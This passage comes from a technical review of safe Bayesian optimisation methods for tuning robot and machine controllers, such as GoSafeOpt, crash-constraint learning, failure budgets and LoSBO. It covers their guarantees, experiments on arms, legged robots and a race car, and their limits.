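A violation rate of 0.1% means about four violations in 4,000 trials. All of them occurred during local search, in settings the model had certified as safe. In the earlier version of the paper, Sukhija and colleagues report that they occurred in the second region and suspect that the limited quantity changes more abruptly there. Crossing the gap therefore introduces a risk that the switching rule does not cover, because a kernel that suits settings near the seed may underestimate how abruptly the quantity changes elsewhere.

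In the simulated path task, constrained Bayesian optimisation performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than 15 unsafe trials on average.

On the real arm, the three settings scaled the manufacturer's reference stiffness in each direction by a factor between 0 and 1.2, with a seed of 0.6 for all three. Sensors measured the state 250 times a second, and the software checked the switching rule 100 times a second. Global search began after 20 trials. In a later trial, the arm headed for the wall, and the backup turned it away.

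GoSafeOpt chose a factor of 1.2, the top of the range, in two of the three directions, and the arm followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's value of 1.0. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm has separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may therefore have jumped ahead within one safe region to better settings that SafeOptSwarm would have reached with more trials.

The 150 trials without a violation are also limited evidence, because even at a 2% risk per trial, 150 trials would have about a 5% chance of producing none. Preparation took further work. The researchers used a simulator to narrow down the kernel, β and the switching distances, and then adjusted some of these values in cautious experiments on the arm.

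### A walking robot

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They tuned the gains that correct errors in the joints' angles and speeds, with a limit on how far the joints could deviate from their planned movement at any moment of the run. The model also took five numbers describing the gait as input, so results from one gait helped to tune another.

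In simulation, over ten repetitions, GoSafeOpt found good gains faster than SafeOpt and performed almost as well as a search without any limits. Neither safe method broke the limit, while the unlimited search broke it in 4.7% of its trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl.

On the real robot, Widmer and colleagues ran only GoSafeOpt, first for the trot and then for the crawl, and repeated the experiment three times. They report no violations in 50 learning steps, apparently for each gait. With the tuned gains, the robot followed its planned movements more closely. It also recovered from pushes and kept its balance with socks on its feet, whereas with the initial gains it tended to fall.

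They were far more cautious about the limit than Baumann and colleagues, using β = 16 instead of 3. They also note that if the user chooses the switching rule's parameters badly, global search can become unsafe or not happen at all.

### From safe settings to safe trials

SafeOpt judges a setting by what would happen if the machine ran it to the end. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt judge the trial as it actually happens, including any switch. Let s_t(τ) be the machine's state at time τ of trial t, and let h(s) be the limited quantity in state s. The requirement is then

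P( h(s_t(τ)) ≤ c for all t and τ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

whichever controller is running at time τ. This is still anytime safety. But the trial at setting 4 in the example satisfies it, although setting 4 would drive the arm into the wall if nothing intervened.

Under SafeOpt, an engineer could keep any setting that had completed a safe trial. With GoSafeOpt, a safe trial does not show that the setting is safe to keep, because the backup may have kept the trial safe and might be absent in normal operation. GoSafeOpt therefore returns only certified settings and settings that completed a run without switching to the backup. One such run is enough because Sukhija and colleagues assume that the same setting always produces the same movement from the same starting state. On a machine exposed to gusts or pushes, the next run could turn out differently.

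Interrupting a trial in time requires frequent measurements of the state. If the arm in the example could move 35 mm between readings instead of 5, even a state that setting 1 had already passed through would fail the test, because its margin is only 30 mm, and every uncertified run would end at once. At 100 checks per second, a hand moving at one metre per second covers 10 mm between checks. Engineers also have to know in advance how far the arm can move between checks, which Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate. They suggest measuring this distance in careful experiments with the seed, or in a simulator.

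The backup has to work from the machine's current state, including its speed. A setting that is safe when the arm starts at rest may fail when the arm is moving fast towards the wall. The measured state must also include everything that affects whether the backup works, because a hidden change, such as a slipping load, can make a recorded backup invalid. Safety filters, which correct individual actions, also intervene during a run, but unlike GoSafeOpt they usually need a model of the machine's movement.

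Finally, the switch takes time, but the proof assumes that the backup acts as soon as the software selects it. If the motors need another 10 milliseconds to respond, the engineer has to add the distance covered in that time to Ξ.

### A jump already in the air

A robot that jumps straight up might have a landing speed limit of 2.5 metres per second. If it leaves the ground at 3 metres per second in one trial, it will be in the air for about 0.6 seconds and, on level ground, land at the same speed. At 250 measurements a second, the software receives about 150 readings during the flight, but all of them come too late because no controller can slow the robot's fall while its feet have nothing to push against.

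GoSafeOpt's rule would have to act while the robot's feet are still on the ground. As the legs extend, the robot's speed becomes less like the speeds in the recorded states, and the software has to stop the push before the robot is moving too fast for any backup to work. If this succeeds, the trial is safe, but the robot never performs the bolder jump, so the trial provides no data on how it would land. The switching rule then offers little advantage over SafeOpt.

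The assumption that nearby states lead to similar outcomes is also less reliable at take-off. A leg can brake the jump while it still touches the ground, but a few milliseconds later, at almost the same position and speed, it has lost contact and no longer can. If a foot slips at that moment, the recorded backups may not help.

The robot can still move its legs in the air, so a limit on their angle at landing could be enforceable until shortly before touchdown, even though the landing speed is already fixed. Whether engineers can rely on interruption therefore depends on which quantity is limited as well as on the machine.

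The walking-robot experiments did not test this case. In the trot and the crawl, at least two feet are meant to stay on the ground. Widmer and colleagues also ran two gaits with flight phases, the flying trot and the pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground for about 0.06 seconds at a time, but they took the gains for these from the model without running a search. To tune a full jump under a limit on landing speed, an engineer would have to certify each jump before take-off or accept that some landings will be too hard.

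## A jumping robot: what is gained by allowing failures

In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) tuned a four-legged robot's jump and accepted that some attempts would fail. The robot crashed at least ten times in 50 trials, and the search found a controller that made it jump 34% higher than earlier manual tuning had.

The robot, Solo, is light and has eight motors, two in each leg. A planning program used an approximate model to calculate the torques for a high jump, and a controller corrected deviations during the movement. The researchers tuned four gains, which set how strongly the knees and hips reacted to errors in position and speed at the start of the jump. Performance was the greatest height the robot's body reached, and a motion capture system measured the body's height 200 times a second.

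High jumps need a lot of current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards go into a safe mode and shut down every motor, and the robot lands badly. This counted as a crash. The limit applied to the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors, but nobody knew in advance what total would trigger a shutdown. The search received a height and a current from each successful jump, but only the label "failure" from a crash.

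Between trials 12 and 34, the search produced mostly high jumps and some crashes. The crashes occurred where the gains for position errors were high, and the search later moved to safer gains, which generally gave lower jumps. The best jump, in trial 26, used gains close to those that crashed the robot. When the researchers repeated this jump ten times, the robot reached 0.784 metres on average, compared with 0.65 metres in the earlier work. The body is already 0.25 metres above the ground at rest, so the height of the jump itself rose from 0.40 to 0.534 metres, an increase of 34%.

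That figure compares automatic with manual tuning. Marco and colleagues did not run a safe search on the robot, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement depended on the crashes. The position of the best gains is indirect evidence that the improvement did depend on them, because an overly cautious current limit would have made the search less likely to explore that region.

### How crashes reveal an unknown limit

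An ordinary Gaussian process needs a number from every trial, which a crash does not supply. A model that only sorts trials into successes and failures could use the crashes, but it would ignore how much current the successful jumps drew. Marco and colleagues built a model that uses both. Let g be the true current at a setting, y the measured current and c the unknown limit. The model weights the possible values of g as follows:

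- After a successful jump, the weight follows a bell curve around y for values up to c, and is zero above c.
- After a crash, the weight is zero below c and the same for all values above it.

The model treats the limit c as a further unknown and estimates it as the value that best fits all the trials and a prior assumption. The limit must lie above the highest current measured in a successful jump, and crashes lower the estimate towards that current. Suppose the robot has survived 104 amperes, and the model predicts 110 ± 4 amperes for a setting that then causes a crash. If the limit were 118, the crash would have required a current at least two standard deviations above the prediction, which has a probability of 2.3%. If the limit were 106, the probability of a crash would be 84%, so the lower limit explains the crash much better.

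For Solo, the estimated limit was 112.3 amperes, and the best jump drew about 7% less. In simulations with a known limit, the estimates were off by about 5% of the quantity's range.

The search chooses its trials as constrained Bayesian optimisation does, but uses the estimated limit. Until a trial succeeds, it chooses them only by their probability of staying below that limit. The method can therefore start without a safe seed or a known limit. Marco and colleagues suggest using the learned limit in later safety mechanisms. An engineer who does this should add a margin, because 112.3 amperes is a best estimate and the true limit could be lower.

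### Penalties and crash reports

In many earlier robot experiments, researchers gave every crash a fixed bad score, or scored a walking robot by how far it got before it fell. A fixed penalty is hard to choose and can create an abrupt drop that a Gaussian process models poorly. In simulation, Marco and colleagues compared such penalties with their own model on three functions for which half of the range was unsafe. They ran each method 100 times, with 100 trials per run. The table gives the average share of safe trials.

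| Method | 2 settings | 6 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| Limit learned from crashes | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| Constrained search with known limit | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| SafeOpt | 100% | – | – |

The search that learned the limit also came closer to the best value than any of the penalty rules. SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, but it never left its first safe region and scaled too poorly to run with six or ten settings. With six settings, the constrained search broke the limit in more than half of its trials, although it knew the true limit and received a measured value after each failure.

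Some tasks have no obvious performance measure. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method for such tasks. A person compares two trials and says which was better, or reports that one crashed. CrashPBO then adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed trial loses to every successful one, so nobody has to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be. For example, twelve successes and three crashes produce 36 artificial comparisons.

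In simulated tests where about half of the range of settings caused crashes, adding crash reports to a search that compared each new trial with the best one so far reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11%, a drop of 63%. Final performance rose slightly. A search that tried two new settings at a time without crash reports had a crash rate of only 18%, and the reduction from that rate to 11% is 39%.

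Menn and colleagues also tuned three real robots. A pendulum failed to swing up in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports, 8 without them and 9 with random settings. With an added weight, the figures were 6, 8 and 12. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. The method does not guarantee safety, and its crash counts can include behavior that users merely disliked. In one task with a self-balancing robot, all three "crashes" were turns that the user found too slow.

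### Spending a limited number of failures

The searches described so far in this section put no limit on the total number of crashes. Stenger and colleagues describe a search with a failure budget as an intermediate case between safe and constrained Bayesian optimisation. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) allows at most B failures in T trials. Its algorithm explores the safe regions it has found while they still offer information, then searches outside them at the risk of failure. The permitted risk depends on how many failures and trials remain.

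Their rule comes from control theory, but a simpler one shows the principle. Suppose the permitted risk in each trial is the number of failures still allowed divided by the number of trials left, starting with 10 failures and 50 trials.

| Situation | Failures left | Trials left | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Six failures in the first 10 trials | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| No failures in the first 30 trials | 10 | 20 | 50% |
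| All ten failures used after 35 trials | 0 | 15 | 0% |

A constrained search would use the same selection rule in all four situations, because it does not count its failures. A safe search would avoid all ten allowed failures, even if a better region lay just beyond its safe set. Allowed failures that remain after the last trial have no use. It also makes sense to take risks early, because the information from a crash can improve only later trials. Once the failure budget is used up, the search has to stop or try only settings predicted to be safe.

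The algorithm also needs a way to choose among the settings that the permitted risk allows. Excursion search looks for places where the unknown cost f is likely to cross a very low level u, because such crossings occur close to the minimum. For one setting x, the score is

score(x) = average over u of [ p(f(x) = u) × E( |f′(x)| given f(x) = u ) ],

where p is a probability density, f′ is the slope and E is the expected value. The levels u are random guesses at the lowest possible cost. At first they lie far below anything measured, which favors uncertain settings. As data accumulate, they move closer to the best measured cost, and the search refines what it has found. In tests on a variety of problems, Marco and colleagues found that their algorithm used its failures more efficiently than existing methods and generally came closer to the optimum.

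### Limiting the total severity

A budget that only counts failures counts a small violation the same as a large one. In *VABO*, Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) limit the total severity of violations instead. They developed the method for vapor compression systems, the machinery inside air conditioners, where a compressor can run slightly too hot for a short time without harm.

The user chooses a function C that turns the amount by which a trial exceeds the limit into a cost. It must be zero if there is no violation and must not fall as violations get larger. The total over all trials must stay within a budget B:

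C(v₁) + C(v₂) + … + C(v_T) ≤ B, with v_t = max(g(x_t) − c, 0).

Before trial t, let B_t be the remaining budget and q the fraction of it that one trial may use. The algorithm considers only settings for which

P( C(v_t) ≤ q × B_t ) ≥ 1 − ε_t,

and among these it runs the one that a constrained search would score highest. If the user chooses the small risks ε_t so that the product of all the factors 1 − ε_t is 1 − δ, the search completes its T trials within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the model is right.

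Setting B from the axis-drive comparison had a predicted vibration of 11 ± 2, with a limit of 10. Suppose the cost is the square of the excess, the total budget is 100, and each trial may use half of what remains. For 20 trials and δ = 5%, each ε_t is about 0.26%, so a setting must stay within the trial's share of the budget with a probability of at least about 99.74%. The first trial may use 50, which corresponds to a vibration of 17.1. Setting B stays below that with a probability of 99.9%, so the search may run it. If the measured vibration is 16, the trial uses 36 and leaves 64. The next trial may use 32, which corresponds to a vibration of 15.7. Another setting with the same prediction would stay below that with a probability of only 99.0%, so the search may not run it.

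With this cost function, one violation of 10 units uses the whole budget, while ten violations of 1 unit use only a tenth of it. A budget of zero turns the guarantee into anytime safety, and an unlimited budget gives ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation. Xu and colleagues thus let the user choose a budget anywhere between these two extremes.

### Bounds on the number of trials

Theorists have studied how many more trials anytime safety requires in simpler problems, where the task is to identify the best option on a list from noisy trials. Without safety limits, the number of trials needed grows with the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the other options, where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best. A difference half as large takes four times as many trials to detect.

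Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, add the condition that every trial must be safe. Their example is a comparison of drugs. A trial of drug i at dose a shows a benefit of aθᵢ and a side effect of aμᵢ, both with random noise. The side effect must never exceed c, so the largest safe dose is c/μᵢ. The greatest safe benefit is crᵢ, where rᵢ = θᵢ/μᵢ, and Δᵢ is now the difference between the greatest safe benefits of the best drug and drug i. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the algorithm may name the wrong drug with probability at most δ, the average number of trials is at least

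(2/3) × ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + r*² + rᵢ²) / Δᵢ²,

where r* belongs to the best drug and the sum runs over all the others.

The 1 in the numerator comes from comparing benefits, as usual, and the other two terms come from learning where the limits lie. If the search runs n trials at the largest safe dose, the measured benefit and the measured side effect each have a variance of 1/n. An error in the measured side effect shifts the estimated safe dose, which adds r²/n to the variance of the estimated greatest safe benefit.

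For example, suppose one drug has a benefit of 1 and a side effect of 1 per unit of dose, and another has a benefit of 0.9 and a side effect of 1.5. If the side effect may not exceed 1, the greatest safe benefits are 1 and 0.6. The term for the second drug is (1 + 1 + 0.36)/0.4² = 14.75, compared with 6.25 if the numerator were only 1. For δ = 5%, the larger numerator raises the lower bound from about 9 trials to 21.

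Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of trials matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, plus a number of start-up trials that does not depend on the differences Δᵢ. The algorithm needs these start-up trials because it begins at a low dose known to be safe and has to raise it in steps. If the limit is 1, the true side effect is 1 per unit and the first dose is 0.2, accurate measurements would let it raise the dose to 0.29, 0.53, 0.81 and 0.93 in the first four rounds. Each round halves the permitted measurement error and so needs roughly four times as many trials as the one before.

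The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that knows in advance which doses it may use, so the terms r*² and rᵢ² do not measure only the extra trials needed to avoid unsafe ones. An algorithm that may exceed the limit must also find out where the limit lies, but it can use higher doses, which give stronger signals. At twice the dose, the benefit and side effect are twice as large relative to the noise, so a quarter of the trials would give the same precision.

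If benefit and side effect are assumed to rise with the dose, but not necessarily linearly, safe trials may never show which drug is best, because a drug's benefit might jump just below the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore let the algorithm exceed the limit by up to a chosen tolerance to find an upper bound on the greatest safe benefit. Part of the number of trials grows with the inverse square of that tolerance. In their simulations, the algorithm needed about half as many trials as SafeOpt, which also used trials to find the exact limit for drugs that were clearly worse. Some of the extra trials needed for safe learning are therefore due to the algorithm rather than the safety requirement.

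### Trials at reduced strength

Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, consider options that share unknown parameters, so that a trial of one option also provides information about others. The search may run an option at reduced strength to stay safe. It begins with a stage of forced trials at a low strength known to be safe. To find an option within ε of the best safe one, this stage needs a number of trials T₀ with

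T₀ ≥ [ 2w(2v/ε − 1) / (λs) ]².

Here w is the width of the confidence region, v is the value of the best option at the strength certified so far, λ measures how well the forced trials cover the different options, and s is the strength of the best option's safety signal. Halving ε makes T₀ roughly four times as large. (The printed formula for λ always gives a negative number, presumably because a division by the number of trials is missing, so the bound is informative about the form of the cost but not its size.)

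In ten runs of a simulation with four options, the safe algorithm needed 4,254 trials on average, and none were unsafe. The ordinary algorithm needed 1,915 on average, but 93.5% of them were unsafe, even though the best option was safe at full strength.

Shang and colleagues list 800 forced trials for both algorithms, so the difference must have arisen after those trials. The two leading options were almost equal, and the quickest way to tell them apart was to run a third option. That option was safe only up to half strength, where a trial provides a quarter as much information as at full strength. The safe algorithm therefore needed more trials at lower strength to get the information that unsafe trials would have provided.

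### When only the answer must be safe

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, permit unsafe trials and require only a safe answer. Let sᵢ be the distance of option i from the limit, on either side, and let Δᵢ be how much worse it is than the best safe option, or zero if it is better. If the options are unrelated, there is one limit and the best safe option is clearly within it, their upper bound amounts to roughly

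ln(1/δ) × [ 1/s*² + Σ 1/Δᵢ² + Σ 1/max(sᵢ, Δᵢ)² ],

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of showing that the best option is safe. The first sum covers the other safe options, which the search must show to be worse. The second sum covers the unsafe options. For these, the search can show either that they are unsafe or that they are worse, and it pays only for whichever is easier.

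Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three options, to which numbers have been added here. The first is the best and lies 0.5 within the limit. The second is only 0.05 worse but exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the search rejects it as unsafe. The third exceeds the limit by just 0.05 but is 0.5 worse than the first, so the search rejects it as inferior. Each option adds 1/0.5² = 4 to the bracket, for a total of 12. An algorithm that first determined whether each option was safe would need a term of 1/0.05² = 400 for the third option alone.

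Under anytime safety, the search could not try the second and third options. Because they are unrelated to the first, safe trials would give no information about them and could never prove that the first option is the best. Safe search therefore needs some link between options, such as a maximum slope, a kernel or an adjustable dose.

Camilleri and colleagues show that, in the worst case, finding the best safe option takes no more trials than finding the best option without any limits, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Even many limits add little, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. However, the answer may exceed the limit by a tolerance ε, so a user who needs strict output-only safety has to tighten the limit by that amount. Simply subtracting their bound from Wang's does not give the number of extra trials needed for anytime safety, because their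 problem has fixed options and Wang's has adjustable doses. They leave safety during the search as an open problem.

### When a failure is affordable

The excursion-search paper compares a tolerable failure to a child falling off a bicycle, which usually does little harm and teaches the child a lot. Its industrial example is a drilling machine that breaks a few drill bits while learning to drill faster. In such cases, the engineer can compare the cost of a failure with the cost of the trials it saves.

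When Menn and colleagues tuned a quadcopter to do backflips, each of three users had two or three crashes in 15 trials. A trial with a crash took a median of 75 seconds because somebody had to reset the drone, compared with 25 seconds for a successful one. A crash therefore added as much time as two successful flights. On the axis drive, a constrained search took 18 trials with five violations, while a safe search took 35.5 with none. The constrained search would be faster overall as long as each trial with a violation took less than 4.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

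This calculation leaves out wear, which may not show until later, and assumes that a failure does not change the machine. Menn and colleagues define a crash as something the system can recover from, and Xu and colleagues warn that large violations can damage expensive hardware in the long term. If the first failure destroys the robot, the remaining budget is useless. If it only weakens a leg, the robot may behave differently in later trials, and the model's earlier data may mislead the search.

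The person who sets the budget may also not be the one harmed by the failures, as with a grinding machine that makes parts for cars. A company can weigh its own money and time against faster learning, but an injured bystander gains nothing from a better controller. Marco and colleagues themselves call for conservative algorithms that forbid any failure in applications such as autonomous driving, where a failure can kill people.

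## When the promise of safety fails: wrong assumptions and changing machines

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the user's assumptions about the machine are right. In a test with a self-driving race car, those assumptions were wrong, and the car broke one of its limits. Wischnewski and two colleagues described the test in a 2019 conference paper, which is reprinted in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023).

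### A race car with an optimistic starting model

DevBot 2.0 is a full-size electric race car. Its planning software calculates a speed for each point of the track from the accelerations that the car may use. SafeOpt tuned a single number θ that scales those accelerations, so a higher θ means a faster lap. One lap was one trial, and three limits applied to the peak values in each lap:

- The wheels could slip by at most 10%.
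- The slip angles of the front and rear axles could differ by at most 0.06 radians. A larger difference means that the front tyres are close to losing their grip.
- The car could stray at most 0.7 metres sideways from its planned line.

In the earlier example with seven speed settings, the model predicted the same vibration everywhere, so it could certify nothing before the first trial. Wischnewski and his colleagues instead gave each limited quantity a starting prediction that rises with θ,

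m(θ) = b × e^(5.5(θ − 1)),

where b is the limit. The curve reaches the limit at θ = 1 and three times the limit at θ = 1.2. They chose it because manual test drives had led them to regard values below 1 as uncritical.

With such a curve, the model can certify settings without any data. At θ = 0.89 it predicts a sideways error of 0.38 metres. With the published standard deviation of 0.1 metres and β = 3, the upper bound is 0.68 metres, just within the limit. The bounds on the other two quantities are also within their limits there. By these figures, the model had certified every value up to almost 0.90 before the first lap.

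On the Monteblanco circuit in Spain, the search settled on θ = 0.83 after 14 laps. Some laps exceeded the slip limit, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the starting curve and the car's real behavior. It does not give the number of violations or report a second run with a corrected curve. Manual tuning had given θ = 0.9, which allows cornering speeds about 4% higher. The safety driver noticed no instability and the data showed none, so the researchers concluded that the 10% limit was probably too strict.

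The kernel's short length scale made the starting curve more influential. It was set to 0.04 so that the car would advance in small steps. With this kernel, results at θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.8 have a correlation of only about 0.07, so slow laps hardly changed the predictions for faster ones. The certificates for fast laps therefore rested almost entirely on the starting curve, which was an optimistic guess, even though a short length scale is normally the cautious choice.

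### A bound that engineers cannot work out

SafeOpt's proof also requires an upper bound B on the unknown function's norm, a measure of how irregular the function is. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of calculating this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*.

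A small calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a function equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another, and the kernel gives the two settings a correlation of r. Every function with these two values has a norm of at least

√(2 / (1 − r)).

The norm is 1.4 when the settings are far apart and r is 0, 4.5 when r = 0.9, and 14.1 when r = 0.99. The function rises and falls by the same amount in all three cases, but the norm is larger when the changes are closer together. An engineer may know the highest vibration a machine can produce without knowing how abruptly it sets in. Measurements give only a lower bound on the norm, because the function may be much more irregular between tested settings.

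All earlier implementations of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues knew of therefore used a rule of thumb, such as a fixed β of 2 or 3. But the formula for β adds a nonnegative term to the norm bound, so a β of 2 can satisfy it only for functions with a norm of at most 2.

### How a narrow interval certifies an unsafe setting

In another version of the seven-speed machine example, the limit is 10 and the model is the same as before, but the vibration at settings 1, 2 and 3 is 2, 6 and 11, so setting 3 is now unsafe. The search measures 2 at setting 1 and calculates upper bounds for the next two settings.

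| | Bound for setting 2 (true value 6) | Bound for setting 3 (true value 11) | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4.9 | 8.0 | setting 3: violation |
| β = 3 | 6.2 | 10.4 | setting 2: safe |
| β = 3.8 | 7.3 | 12.3 | setting 2: safe |

With β = 2, setting 3 counts as safe, and the search chooses it because it is the more uncertain of the two. The true value lies more than three standard deviations above the prediction. The model gives this a probability of less than 0.1%, but its probabilities are unreliable if the machine is more irregular than the model assumes.

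With β = 3, the search runs setting 2, measures 6 and raises its bound for setting 3 to 11.5, so it stops before running setting 3. This was partly luck, because its first bound, 10.4, was also below the true value but happened to be above the limit. Any function with these three values has a norm of at least 3.8 under this kernel. With exact measurements, β equals B, so the proof would have required a β of at least 3.8.

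### Violation rates in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues tested how much a wrong β matters. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and made 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. With β = 2, the true function left its bounds somewhere in 27% of these sets on average, but this share varied greatly between functions. As described, the measurements covered only 0 to 1, while the bounds were checked from −2 to 2, so some of these errors may lie far from any data.

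A wrong bound causes a violation only if the search acts on it. They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times per function, with β either fixed at 2 or calculated from an assumed norm. The calculated value was

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ)),

where R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed by the model, and D is a determinant that grows as the search collects information. D depends only on the settings tried so far, so a computer can evaluate the formula during the search. The permitted risk δ was 1%. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the search achieved.

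| Search | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

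With the norm set to 2.5, the average rate of 0.86% is below the permitted 1%, but this does not fulfil the guarantee, which covers each function separately. An engineer tuning a single machine faces a 13% risk if it resembles the worst function in the test.

Choosing a very high norm to be safe makes the search more likely to get stuck. With twice the correct value, more than two thirds of the searches never got beyond their starting point, and even with the correct value, 30% did not. A user who sees a search get stuck will be tempted to lower β until it moves, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

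A wrong length scale can also cause violations. When the model's length scale was four times too long, the search broke the limit in 12.57% of all runs, according to Fiedler and colleagues. (They give 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function, which is less than that average, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.)

### A known slope instead of a norm

The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting is worth trying. The certificates come from the slope rule introduced with the seven speed settings. After a trial at x_t with the measured value y_t, a setting x counts as safe if

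y_t + E + L × d(x, x_t) ≤ c,

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the maximum slope and d is the distance between the settings. The proof takes one line. The true value at x_t is at most y_t + E, and on the way to x it can rise by at most L × d. If L and E are correct, no trial can be unsafe, so the guarantee is certain rather than probable. β no longer affects safety, and the user can adjust it freely during the search.

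On the machine with vibrations of 2, 6 and 11, the steepest rise is 5 per setting. With L = 5 and exact measurements, LoSBO certifies setting 2 after the first trial. It measures 6 there, calculates that setting 3 could reach 11, and stops. If the engineer had assumed L = 3, the bound for setting 3 after the first trial would have been 8. The search could then have gone straight to setting 3 and caused the same violation as under β = 2.

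Engineers can at least reason about a slope, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the machine would defeat the purpose, because those trials would already have to be safe. Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope is easier to interpret but usually unknown as well. In the simulations, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%. The zero in the table therefore confirms that LoSBO works with a correct slope, but doesn't show that a user could have found one.

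A single Lipschitz constant L must also cover the steepest part of the whole range. If performance drops abruptly when a drone crashes, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' second quadrotor experiment, L has to be very large and the search can hardly move. If the drop is a true jump, no finite L is large enough.

If the noise bound E is only as large as the largest measurement error, the machine may make an emergency stop at a safe setting. Suppose the limit is 10, the error is at most 0.5 and the true value at some setting is 9.8. The sensor may read 10.3 and trigger a stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest setting E to twice the largest error. The certificate then leaves enough room for both the true value and the reading to stay within the limit.

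LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof does not carry over, because it relies on using the same model to certify settings as safe and to choose among them. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores poorly in some cases, although they found none in their tests.

LoSBO's safe set also has a simple shape, because each trial certifies a ball around its setting with radius (c − y_t − E)/L. For example, if the limit is 10, the error is at most 0.5 and the slope is at most 3, a trial that measures 6 certifies every setting within about 1.17. A second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, searches these balls one by one without a grid, so it can tune more parameters at once.

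### Bounds from sampled functions

Tokmak and colleagues, whose pendulum experiment appeared in the first section, replace both the norm and the slope with a random generator, which the user specifies to produce functions that could plausibly describe the machine. In each trial, the algorithm draws many of these functions, adjusts each one to fit the measurements taken so far, allowing for random noise, and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as its bounds.

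If the true function is one more draw from the same generator as the samples, its value at a single setting is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m sampled values. The chance that it lies above or below all of them is therefore 2/(m + 1), which is 10% with 19 samples.

The bounds have to hold at all settings at once, which takes more samples. In one example with 1,000 settings, Tokmak and colleagues wanted to be 99.9% confident that the risk of an error anywhere was at most 10%. The standard theory required 21,338 sampled functions. Only a few of these functions touch the bounds anywhere, and a newer theory bases its estimate of the bounds' reliability on how many do. With this theory, 674 functions were enough, and 28 of them determined the bounds.

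The generator can include functions with jumps, which a maximum slope excludes. But the result depends on the real machine resembling the generated functions. Even then, the stated risk is an average over all the functions the generator could produce. In Fiedler and colleagues' test, the average was 3.95% but the worst function had 28.62%, a difference that an average guarantee would permit. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they give up protection against the worst case, and leave the effects of a wrong generator to future work.

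### Limiting the share of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about the shape of the constraint function. In exchange, their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows some violations but guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays at or below a chosen level α. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a model's uncertainty estimates according to how often the model has been wrong.

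The algorithm keeps a running score Δ. After each trial it adds

η × (v − a),

where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a is a target slightly below α, and η determines how strongly the algorithm reacts. It then chooses β so that a normal variable would lie within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. If Δ is 0 or less, β is 0. If Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the search may run only the safe seed.

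In one test, Zhang and colleagues allowed violations in 30% of 50 trials and set η to 2. If Δ starts at 0, the target a is about 0.276. Suppose the first trial is a violation and the next three are safe.

| Before trial | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | infinite, seed only |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 |

By the fifth trial, β is back at 0, and the search accepts any setting whose predicted value is within the limit, even if the predicted probability of a violation is almost 50%. The proof depends on the jump to the seed. Since Δ can never rise far above 1, the number of violations can never far exceed the target. This requires the seed to be safe and a to be positive. With η = 2 and Δ starting at 0, a is positive only if the user allows more than 1.5 violations in total, so the method can't provide anytime safety by setting α = 0.

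Sensor noise can hide a violation. The version for noisy measurements therefore counts a trial as a violation unless the reading is inside the limit by a set margin. If the noise is normally distributed, the margin for 25 trials and a 10% risk of missing the target would be about 2.6 standard deviations.

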